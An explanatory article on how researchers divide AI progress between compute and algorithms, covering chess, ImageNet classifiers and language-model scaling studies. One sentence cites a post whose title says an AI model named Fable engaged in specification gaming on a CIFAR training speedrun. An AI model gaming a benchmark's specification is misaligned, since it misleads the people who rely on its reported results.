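# Why compute and algorithms account for different shares of progress in different areas of AI

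## What does it mean to split progress between compute and algorithms?

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs have improved because developers run them on more and faster hardware, and because researchers find methods that get more out of each calculation. Studies of how much each has contributed go back more than a decade. They matter for forecasting, because a field that has progressed mostly because of bigger computers should slow down when computers stop getting bigger.

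Published estimates of compute's share of progress vary widely. For language models, which predict and write text, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) attributes 60–95% of the gains to compute. For image classification, where a program names the object in a picture, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) attributes a little under half to compute, about as much as to algorithms. For chess, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) puts compute's share at 88%, while the blog post *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) puts it at 30–50%.

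The two chess figures cover different periods (1957 to 2019 and 2013 to 2021), which could explain some of the gap. But they also measure different quantities, despite having similar names.

### Compute in training and compute at run time

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a system uses. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Some publications use the word more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed expert review, uses it to include hardware, software and infrastructure.

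A system can use compute at two stages. Training compute goes into building the system, such as when a neural network adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) to fit a set of examples. Run-time compute, also called inference compute, goes into each answer the finished system gives. A chess program that searches millions of positions before every move uses a lot of run-time compute.

| Field | Where most of the compute goes | What studies usually count |
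|---|---|---|
| Language models | Training, with a growing part at run time | FLOP in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training |
| Image classification | Training | FLOP in training |
| Chess and Go | Run time, plus training for programs with neural networks | Positions examined, or operations per second |
| Protein structure prediction | Run time in older programs, training in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's neural network | Processors × speed × time |
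| SAT solving and linear programming | Run time | Speed of the machine, often under a time limit |

The last row covers two classical problems. A SAT solver looks for a way to make a logical formula true, and a linear programming solver looks for the best plan under linear constraints.

The split depends on which kind of compute a study counts, because developers can trade compute used to train a model for compute used to run it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that developers add to a language model after its main training. In one of them, the model writes 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model picks the best. This improved results at least as much as a 26-fold increase in training compute would have, and added only about 0.05% to the cost of training. Anyone who counts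 only training compute will attribute nearly all of this improvement to better algorithms, even though the technique also made each answer about 200 times as expensive to produce.

More compute can also come from cheaper chips or bigger budgets. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) separates the two for the largest training runs of 2012–2018, whose compute grew 300,000-fold, far more than chips improved. A study that compares an old desktop computer with a new one doesn't capture growth in budgets.

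### Measuring algorithms in units of compute

Algorithmic progress is any change that lets a system reach the same performance with less compute. Measuring progress by the compute saved lets us compare different areas of AI, even though nobody knows how many points of chess rating equal one percentage point of accuracy on photographs.

In practice, researchers usually attribute to "algorithms" whatever progress compute does not explain, which often includes gains from better data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens the usual estimate to the Solow residual in economics, the part of a country's growth that labour and capital do not explain. Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of cleaner training text from that of methods that learn more from the same text. A newsletter post from the research institute Epoch AI says "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer,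 since better data may account for most of what researchers have measured under that name. Studies also treat the quantity of data differently. Erdil and Besiroglu give it its own share, whereas Ho and colleagues count it as part of compute, because training on more text takes more operations.

The basic unit is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an older method's compute would have to grow to match a newer method. Davidson and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

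1. Train a system the old way with a given amount of compute and measure its performance.
2. Train it with the new method and the same compute, and measure the better performance.
3. Estimate how much compute the old method would need to reach that better performance.
4. Divide the compute from step 3 by the compute from step 1.

If the old method would need five times as much compute, the gain is 5. Step 3 is usually the weak point because it tends to involve a training run that nobody has done. There may also be no answer, if no realistic amount of compute would bring the old method up to the new level.

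Effective compute is the compute a system used multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of its methods. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in training compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, and got a 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute. The doubling time is how long algorithmic progress takes to double effective compute, which is also how long it takes to halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. A 16-fold gain over four years is four doublings, so the doubling time is 12 months.

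Splitting progress between compute and algorithms is simplest when a new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, but many methods do not. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. A scale-dependent innovation is a method whose gain changes, usually growing, as more compute is used.

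AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised the same worry about chess in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He proposed two sets of matches between an old program and a new one. The first would find how little compute the new program needs to play as well as the old program on old hardware. The second would find how much compute the old program needs to play as well as the new program on modern hardware. In his hypothetical example, the new program might need only 1% of the old hardware, a 100-fold gain, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new hardware. Both numbers would be correct, but the second includes the benefit of designing the program for bigger computers. Christiano wanted to count that benefit as a third factor, separate from better software and faster machines.

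### Three ways of getting a share

**Regression on compute.** An analyst plots the performance of many past systems against the logarithm of their compute and fits a line. The variance explained, or R², is the share of the spread in performance that the line accounts for, from 0 to 1. Thompson and colleagues did this for 31 chess programs, found an R² of 0.88, and attributed the other 12% to algorithms and everything else. But R² only measures how closely performance and compute moved together. If programs and machines improve together for sixty years, the points will sit close to the line whichever caused the gains. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that extra compute improves results. Those experiments are good evidence that compute helps, but they do not establish that it caused 88% of the improvement.

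A **swap experiment** runs old programs on new machines and new programs on old machines. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran modern SAT solvers on a computer from 1999 and solvers from around 2000 on a computer from 2019. They gave each solver 900 seconds per problem and counted how many problems it solved. This method needs no statistical model to interpret the result, but it does need old software that still runs and a task that is neither too hard for the old systems nor too easy for the new ones.

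**A fitted scaling law, divided by Shapley values.** A swap is seldom practical for large neural networks, since it would mean training a decade-old design with today's compute. Researchers fit a formula and let it predict the missing cases. Ho and colleagues began with a known scaling law for language models:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the remaining letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow by a fixed percentage each year to represent better methods, and fitted the formula to published scores. The fitted formula predicts the score for any combination of methods and compute, such as the methods of 2012 with the compute of 2021. They converted these predictions into shares using Shapley values,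 a method from game theory that addresses a difficulty the swap experiment also has.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) combined these methods in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They ran a regression on 809 language models, with extra terms for the release period and the developer, and used Shapley values to divide up the R². Compute explained about a third of the differences in performance among all the models. In a separate calculation for the best models, it accounted for 80–90% of performance. Both figures come from the same dataset and regression.

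### Why the order of upgrading matters

The difficulty is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose an old and a new program each try 100 puzzles, on an old and on a new machine, and solve this many:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Old program** | 20 | 40 |
| **New program** | 30 | 70 |

Total progress is 50 puzzles, from 20 to 70. Someone who buys the new machine first goes from 20 to 40, then gains another 30 by installing the new program, so the program accounts for 30 of the 50 puzzles, or 60%. Someone who installs the program first goes from 20 to 30, then gains the other 40 from the machine, so the program accounts for only 10 of the 50, or 20%.

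Neither person has made a mistake. The new program alone adds 10 puzzles and the new machine alone adds 20. Another 20 can be solved only with both, perhaps because the new program needs more memory than the old machine has. Each person counts those 20 toward whichever upgrade comes second.

A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. The program adds 30 or 10 puzzles depending on the order, so its value is 20. The machine adds 20 or 40, so its value is 30. The algorithmic share is therefore 20 of the 50 puzzles, or 40%. With two factors, this method splits the joint gain equally between them. With three, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's study of algorithms, compute and data, there are six orders to average over instead of two.

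The averaging is fair in that it treats all factors alike, and the shares always add up to the whole, but it is still a convention. A buyer who owns the old machine and cannot afford another will get 10 puzzles from the new program, which the 40% share does not predict.

### The log share

A simpler calculation needs only two numbers. Let A be the algorithmic multiplier (the compute-equivalent gain over some period) and C the compute multiplier (the factor by which compute grew over the same period). The log share of algorithms is

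ln(A) / (ln(A) + ln(C))

If algorithms become 10 times as efficient while compute grows 100-fold, A is 10 and C is 100. Their natural logarithms are about 2.3 and 4.6, so the share from algorithms is 2.3/6.9, or one third. The calculation uses logarithms because the two gains multiply. Together they make effective compute 1,000 times larger, which is three tenfold steps, one from algorithms and two from compute.

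The same share can be calculated from doubling times. If algorithms double effective compute every 12 months and compute doubles every 6, compute doubles twice for each algorithmic doubling, and the algorithmic share is again one third. A field can therefore have fast algorithmic progress but a low algorithmic share because its compute grew even faster.

When performance rises by the same number of points for every tenfold increase in compute, the log share equals the share of points gained, and the order of upgrades doesn't matter. Thompson and colleagues fitted a line like this to chess, with each tenfold increase adding 242 points of Elo (a rating in which a fixed difference implies a fixed expected score). Real programs can deviate widely from this line. When hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, repeatedly halved the compute of one modern chess program,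 the first halving lowered its rating by 14 points and the last by 335.

The formula also assumes that A is a single number. In Christiano's made-up chess results, the gain is 100 at the old program's level of play and 10,000 at the new program's level. If the new machine is 1,000 times as fast as the old one, the algorithmic share is 40% using the first value and 57% using the second.

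## How much of the progress in image classification came from algorithms?

Most measurements of progress in image classification come from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs sorted by the object they show. From 2010 to 2017, research groups competed each year on a part of it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. From 2012 on, entrants received 1,281,167 labelled photographs for training and 50,000 for checking their work, in 1,000 categories that included 120 breeds of dog. The organisers scored each program on another 100,000 photographs whose labels they kept secret.

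Each photograph has only one correct label, even if it shows several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program cannot determine which one to name. The contest therefore allowed five guesses per picture and accepted the answer if any of them matched, a measure called top-5 accuracy. Top-1 accuracy, which is stricter, counts only the first guess.

The winning top-5 error in the ImageNet classification contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, the contest's final year, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The biggest drop came in 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million parameters, had an error of 16.4% and the runner-up 26.2%. The two main studies of algorithmic progress both start from AlexNet, so their estimates leave out AlexNet's own improvement.

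### Retraining networks to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown measured how much training compute networks from different years needed to reach the same accuracy, 79.1% top-5, which was the score of an AlexNet they had trained themselves. They trained open-source versions of well-known networks on ImageNet, with few changes to the suggested settings, and recorded how many epochs (passes through the training set) each one needed to match AlexNet. They then calculated the compute by multiplying the number of epochs by the number of images per epoch and the number of operations per image.

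These networks each set a new record for efficiency:

| Network | Year | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in operations per epoch | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× (an increase) | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
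| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

The compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. GoogLeNet used more compute per epoch than AlexNet but needed far fewer epochs, while the ShuffleNets saved compute mostly by using less per epoch. Hernandez and Brown credit several ideas, including sparser connections between a network's units, shortcuts that let signals skip layers, and automated searches for better designs, but they did not measure each one's contribution separately.

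"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" compares the 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency with Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, which gives an 11-fold gain over the same period. On a log scale, algorithms account for 61% of the combined gain. But the 11-fold figure leaves out growth in spending. The share of algorithms falls to 20% if the 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 is compared with the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs. Those runs included systems for other tasks, such as playing games, so 20% isn't a share for image classification either.

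The 44-fold figure also depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its designers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning-rate schedule (which controls how much a network changes at each step) for every network except AlexNet, which often made the newer ones look two to four times as efficient. But designers had tuned the newer networks for final accuracy rather than for passing AlexNet's score quickly, so more tuning could have raised the figure.

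The pace was almost the same for a harder target, matching the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50, a network from 2015. Four years later, this took a tenth of the compute, with the compute needed halving every 17 months.

### Fitting an equation to published results

Erdil and Besiroglu did not retrain anything. They collected published results for 124 image classifiers, taking at most three from any one paper, and estimated each one's training compute from its design, the size of its training set and the number of epochs. They left out re-implementations of older networks, and networks that came from automated searches. They then fitted an equation for top-1 accuracy, P:

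σ⁻¹(P) = σ⁻¹(σ(C) × σ(D)) + ε

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(data)

C is effective compute and D is effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, σ⁻¹ is its inverse, and ε is random noise. Compute and data are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used (4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and 1.28 million images), so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet.

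| Term | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| α₁ | Effective compute of AlexNet in 2012 | 0.889 |
| α_year | Yearly gain from methods that make better use of compute | 0.159 |
| α_compute | Gain from multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) | 0.154 |
| β₁ | Effective data of AlexNet in 2012 | 1.783 |
| β_year | Yearly gain from methods that make better use of data | 0.019 |
| β_data | Gain from multiplying the number of images by e | 0.063 |

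For AlexNet, the compute factor σ(C) is 0.71 and the data factor σ(D) is 0.86. Their product is 0.61, so the equation predicts an accuracy of 61%, close to the actual 63%. With AlexNet's compute and images but the methods of 2022, the predicted accuracy rises to 81%. With AlexNet's images and the methods of 2012 but 10,000 times the compute, it rises to 78%. Because the two factors multiply, a shortage of data limits how much more compute can improve accuracy. With AlexNet's images and the methods of 2012, the predicted accuracy could never exceed 86%, however much compute was used.

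Dividing α_year by α_compute gives the extra compute that one year of better methods is worth, which is 1.03 in natural logarithms, or a factor of about 2.8. Erdil and Besiroglu also repeated the fit on resampled versions of their data and got an average doubling time for effective compute of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. That is a 2.5-fold gain per year, with an interval from 1.4-fold to about 10-fold. The equation assumes a constant pace because there were too few models to estimate a separate pace for each year.

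Better methods can enter the equation as if they increased either compute or data. Compute-augmenting methods reach the same accuracy with less compute, while data-augmenting methods reach it with fewer images. (This differs from the usual meaning of "data augmentation", which is making extra training images by cropping or flipping existing ones.) EfficientNet's 22-fold reduction in epochs is compute-augmenting because the network still trains on the full set of images.

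Most of the measured progress was compute-augmenting, meaning that newer algorithms needed less compute to reach the same performance. The data do not establish that methods also got better at learning from a limited number of images, because the interval for β_year, which measures that change over time, includes zero.

### The split between compute, data and algorithms

Erdil and Besiroglu used the equation to calculate Shapley values for pairs of well-known networks. The shares vary a lot between pairs. In this selection, BiT-L is a large network from 2019, and the two ViT networks, from 2020 and 2022, use the transformer design that also underlies most language models.

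| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | ResNet-50 (2015) | 64.9% | 35.1% | – |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 (2016) | 70.6% | 29.3% | – |
| AlexNet | BiT-L (2019) | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 (2020) | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e (2022) | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

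Over the longest span, from AlexNet to ViT-e, algorithms account for 41.6% of the gain, of which 36.0 percentage points are compute-augmenting and 5.6 are data-augmenting. Epoch AI's summary of the study rounds the overall split to 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. Counting data as part of compute, as Ho and colleagues do for language models, gives roughly 40% for algorithms and 60% for compute from the same results.

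Algorithms' share of the progress was highest in the early years, when the networks being compared trained on the same number of images, so none of the gain could come from more data. From ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, algorithms accounted for only a quarter of the gain, and data for another quarter.

The log share gives a similar answer for the middle of the table. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the training compute of ViT-H/14 at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 8,500 times AlexNet's. Algorithmic efficiency that doubles every 8.95 months grows about 1,700-fold in eight years. Together, these figures give algorithms a log share of 45%, close to the Shapley figure of 43.7%, although the log share leaves out data.

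### Why the two rates differ

Doubling every 8.95 months would make training about 670 times as efficient over seven years, but Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold gain. The two results may not conflict, since Hernandez and Brown's doubling time of 16 months is well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval. Erdil and Besiroglu still offer two reasons for the gap.

The estimates differ partly because they use different accuracy targets. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute but may be unable to reach a hard one, so harder targets make algorithmic progress look faster. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the compute needed to reach a top-1 accuracy of 60% halves every 7.7 months, compared with every 5.4 months for 84% and every 0.67 months for 88%. AlexNet's accuracy, which Hernandez and Brown used as their target, is at the easy end of this range. Even there, Erdil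 and Besiroglu's halving time is less than half of Hernandez and Brown's, so the choice of target cannot explain most of the gap.

Their other reason is that a retrained AlexNet runs on modern code libraries, which make better use of the chips and could hide part of the progress since 2012. Such gains can be large when measured in money. Hernandez and Brown cite a public contest, DAWNBench, in which the cost of training to ResNet-50's accuracy fell 184-fold, partly through cheaper computing and fuller use of the hardware. But both studies mainly count operations, and a faster library usually performs the same operations in less time, so software probably doesn't explain much of the difference.

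The studies counted different portions of each training run, which probably matters more. Hernandez and Brown counted compute only up to the epoch in which a network matched AlexNet, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu counted whole runs, in which designers were trying for the highest possible accuracy. The samples differ too. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded networks that came partly from an automated search, such as EfficientNet, the last step in the 44-fold gain. The retrained AlexNet also started from better initial parameter values than the original, which makes the later gains look smaller.

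### Work since 2022

No newer estimate for image classification has replaced these two, the later of which is from 2022. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still quotes the 44-fold gain and the 16-month halving time, and *GATE* uses Erdil and Besiroglu's rate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists recent estimates of software progress, but they are for language models.

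A later criticism of the language-model estimates also applies here. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that developers with better methods may also use more or less compute than others in the same year. Erdil and Besiroglu's equation treats all methods from one year as equally good. If the best developers also used the most compute, the equation would attribute some of the gains from their methods to compute and underestimate the rate of algorithmic progress; if they used less compute than others, it would overestimate it.

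The equation also gives each year's compute-augmenting methods the same multiplier at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that this assumption fails for language models, where the gain from switching to transformers grew with compute. The same may be true for images. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who shrank a vision transformer until it used no more compute than an image-recognition network from 1989, and found that it performed poorly. A single rate of progress may therefore overstate how much newer methods help when little compute is available.

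Researchers, and now AI models, are still finding ways to train image classifiers faster. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, the AI model Fable sped up training on CIFAR, a benchmark of tiny images, by starting with shrunken versions and switching to full size later. This technique was already common in work on ImageNet.

Progress in the basic design of vision transformers looks slower. *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) combined five years of refinements, many of them from language models, and compared the result with DeiT-III, a strong design from 2022. At nearly equal compute, the medium-sized version reached 84.2% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.8% for DeiT-III. Starting from 83.8%, Erdil and Besiroglu's equation would give about 86% after four years with compute and data fixed. But Wang and colleagues deliberately kept the basic transformer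 structure and did not try for the highest possible score, so their result is only weak evidence that algorithmic progress in the whole field has slowed.

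## How much of the progress in language models came from algorithms?

The standard estimate for language models comes from Ho and colleagues, who adapted Erdil and Besiroglu's approach from images to text. They gathered results for more than 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers, and used the 231 for which they knew the publication date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the score on one of three long-standing test sets. Two of the test sets come from Wikipedia, and the third is the Penn Treebank. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and their training compute spans more than eight orders of magnitude.

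The scores are perplexities. Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the loss, so the two measures rank models in the same order. A perplexity of 20 means that a model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely next words.

### A scaling law with yearly improvement

The formula splits a model's loss into two errors, one from having too few parameters and one from training on too little text. Better methods shrink both:

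L = a/N_eff^α + b/D_eff^β

N_eff = N × exp(g_N × (year − start year))

D_eff = D × exp(g_D × (year − start year))

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N, D | Actual number of parameters and amount of training text |
| N_eff, D_eff | The same quantities, inflated to reflect better methods |
| a, b | Size of each error, estimated separately for each test collection |
| α, β | How quickly each error shrinks as N_eff or D_eff grows |
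| g_N, g_D | Yearly growth in N_eff and D_eff from better methods alone |

Ho and colleagues dropped the constant E, the loss that no model can avoid, because they could not estimate it well from their data and including it barely changed the results.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective text. To use invented numbers, if better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective text every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

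Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), a fall of about 2.7-fold a year. They tried around 90 versions of the formula, and pooling the ten best gave a similar estimate of 7.8 months but a wider interval, 1.5 to 17.6. Using updated data, Epoch AI has since reported an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, although the central estimate stayed at about 3-fold.

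### How compute's share changed

To divide progress between compute and algorithms, Ho and colleagues calculated Shapley values for the drop in perplexity between pairs of models. The models include Gopher, a large transformer from DeepMind, and an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a design that processes text one piece at a time and was the main one before the transformer. They counted growth in both parameters and training text as compute.

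| From | To | Compute | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59.2% | 40.8% |
| Simple recurrent network | Transformer (2018) | 67.1% | 32.9% |
| Simple recurrent network | Gopher (2021) | 78.2% | 21.8% |
| LSTM | Transformer | 79.3% | 20.8% |
| LSTM | Gopher | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| Transformer | GPT-2 (2019) | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Transformer | Gopher | 87.2% | 12.8% |

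The 60–95% range for compute comes from these pairs. Algorithms accounted for about 40% of progress at the start of the period and roughly 5–13% for pairs that begin with the 2018 transformer.

Algorithmic progress does not seem to have slowed down. Ho and colleagues let its pace change once, at the start of a chosen year between 2016 and 2020. The estimated pace after the change was slightly faster for most choices of year and much faster for 2017. Their preferred explanation is that spending on compute grew rapidly, especially around 2018 and 2019, and outpaced steady algorithmic progress.

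A rougher calculation in the same paper attributes a larger share of progress to algorithms. If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient, while compute grew about a million-fold. On a log scale, algorithms then account for 42% of the growth in effective compute. This share is based on a trend, whereas the Shapley values are shares of the drop in perplexity between particular models.

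No pair of models in the dataset shows a gain anywhere near 22,000-fold. Nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute for such a comparison, so the number depends on the assumption that each year's methods multiply efficiency by the same factor at every scale.

### Testing the components one by one

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They ran ablations on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an alternative and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

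| Component | Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the network | Before each step instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters | AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67× |
| Position encoding, which marks the order of words | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| Activation function, applied to each unit's output | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
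| Learning-rate schedule | Several common choices | Under 1.05× |

The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach the same loss. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from the switch to transformers, gives a predicted factor of 21.7. One likely reason for the gap is that the parts of a modern network work well together, so putting a single old part into it hurts performance more than that part did in the older network it came from. Estimates that multiply the gains from separate ablations will therefore tend to be too high.

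Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough figures from other papers. Mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network for each piece of text, contribute about 2×. Better data contributes at most 3×, and better ways of cutting text into pieces contribute about 1.6×. Including these brings the total to 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

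### Gains that grow with compute

The next experiment compared whole families of models. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Loss above an estimated unavoidable level of 1.9 falls in proportion to C^(−α), where C is training compute and α is 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, which is about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach the harder target of 4.4. Based on the fitted curves, the ratio is 77 at the amount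 of compute developers typically used in 2017.

Most later refinements had no such effect. A "retro" transformer, with four components returned to their early form, had an α of 0.089, close to that of the modern transformer. Switching the optimizer also made little difference to the slope.

The other scale-dependent innovation was a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Under a 2020 rule named after the physicist Jared Kaplan, developers used a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with their model Chinchilla that model size and text should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. The two rules give similar results for small models, which Kaplan's experiments had used, but Kaplan's rule becomes less efficient by comparison as scale increases.

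Gundlach and colleagues then extended these results to the typical compute of notable models in 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes that do not depend on scale, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

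The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total, but some of their gain remains on a small computer, where a transformer still beats an LSTM. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the changes together give a gain of about 20×, which is 37% of the 2023 gain on a log scale.

The figure of 22,000× is still 6.5 times the total of 3,360×, but Ho and colleagues calculated their figure for 2014 to 2023, while Gundlach and colleagues counted from 2012. Yearly rates are therefore easier to compare. The reconstruction gives about 2.1× a year, or a doubling every 11 months, which is slower than the central estimate of 8.4 months but well inside its interval.

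The reconstruction depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI estimated that the largest LSTM runs in an earlier version of the paper used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves have to hold over another five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% either way, while holding the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gives totals ranging from 485× to 35,860×. The central estimate has also changed between versions, and was 6,930× in the one that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The scale-dependent share stayed near 90% in both versions, so it is the more dependable finding.

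Nobody has spent much effort on scaling LSTMs, and better settings might narrow their gap with transformers. But the experiments may also understate the gap, because they used passages of only 128 tokens, and Ho and colleagues note that transformers may gain most on passages of more than 1,000.

### Why the choice of baseline matters

If a method's advantage grows with compute, measured algorithmic progress can continue even after people stop inventing new methods. The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, gives an example. Suppose developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models. If transformers' advantage over LSTMs was ten times as large at 2025 levels of compute as at 2018 levels, a study like that of Ho and colleagues would record a further tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years.

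The post's author concludes that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the method. Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm have contributed less than a 10× gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.

Gundlach and colleagues' curves also show that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Modern mixture-of-experts models, trained with more compute each year, improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM. Relative to an ordinary modern transformer, their gain is a constant 2×, so the yearly rate is zero.

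This distorts an estimate less when the baseline changes often. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare new methods with those of a few months earlier. Compute grows little in that time, so the distortion would be small. It could be much larger in a comparison that reaches back to 2012, because compute has grown far more since then.

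Scale dependence brings back the problem that the split between compute and algorithms depends on the order of upgrades. The transformer's extra advantage at large scale required both the invention and the bigger computer. The formula behind the 60–95% range has no term for such a joint gain, so it counts the gain under either compute or algorithms.

### If better developers use more compute

Whitfill's objection, which also applies to the image-classification estimates, is that developers can differ in how good their methods are, even in the same year. Suppose tenfold more compute is worth 10 points on some test. This year lab A trains a model, and lab B trains one with ten times the compute and methods worth another 5 points, so B scores 15 points higher. An analyst who assumes that both labs have equally good methods will conclude that tenfold more compute is worth 15 points.

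Next year both labs use ten times as much compute and find methods worth 10 points, so both scores rise by 20. The analyst credits 15 points to compute and only 5 to methods. Since 5 points is a third of what the analyst thinks a tenfold increase in compute is worth, the analyst estimates algorithmic progress at 10^(1/3), or 2.2×, when the true figure is 10×.

If B's methods had been 5 points worse than A's, the analyst would have concluded that tenfold more compute was worth 5 points and that algorithmic progress was 1,000×. Modest differences between labs can therefore raise or lower the estimate considerably. According to Epoch AI, Whitfill found that the true rate could be up to nine times slower than the 2024 study's estimate. One of that study's researchers calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in the newsletter post.

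One partial remedy is to include a term for each developer in the regression, as Mertens and colleagues did, which removes lasting differences between developers. Another is to measure the value of compute only among models that one developer built with the same methods, and a third is to run controlled experiments, as Gundlach and colleagues did. Epoch AI's post also notes that the open model gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies an improvement of 2–5× a year. The post still treats a rate of several times a year as likely because different methods lead to it. However, most of those methods use the same kind of public data on past models, so they share its gaps.

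### How much of the gain came from better data

The designs of language models have changed too little for very fast algorithmic progress to seem plausible. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If algorithmic efficiency had grown 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet both models are transformers with many parts in common.

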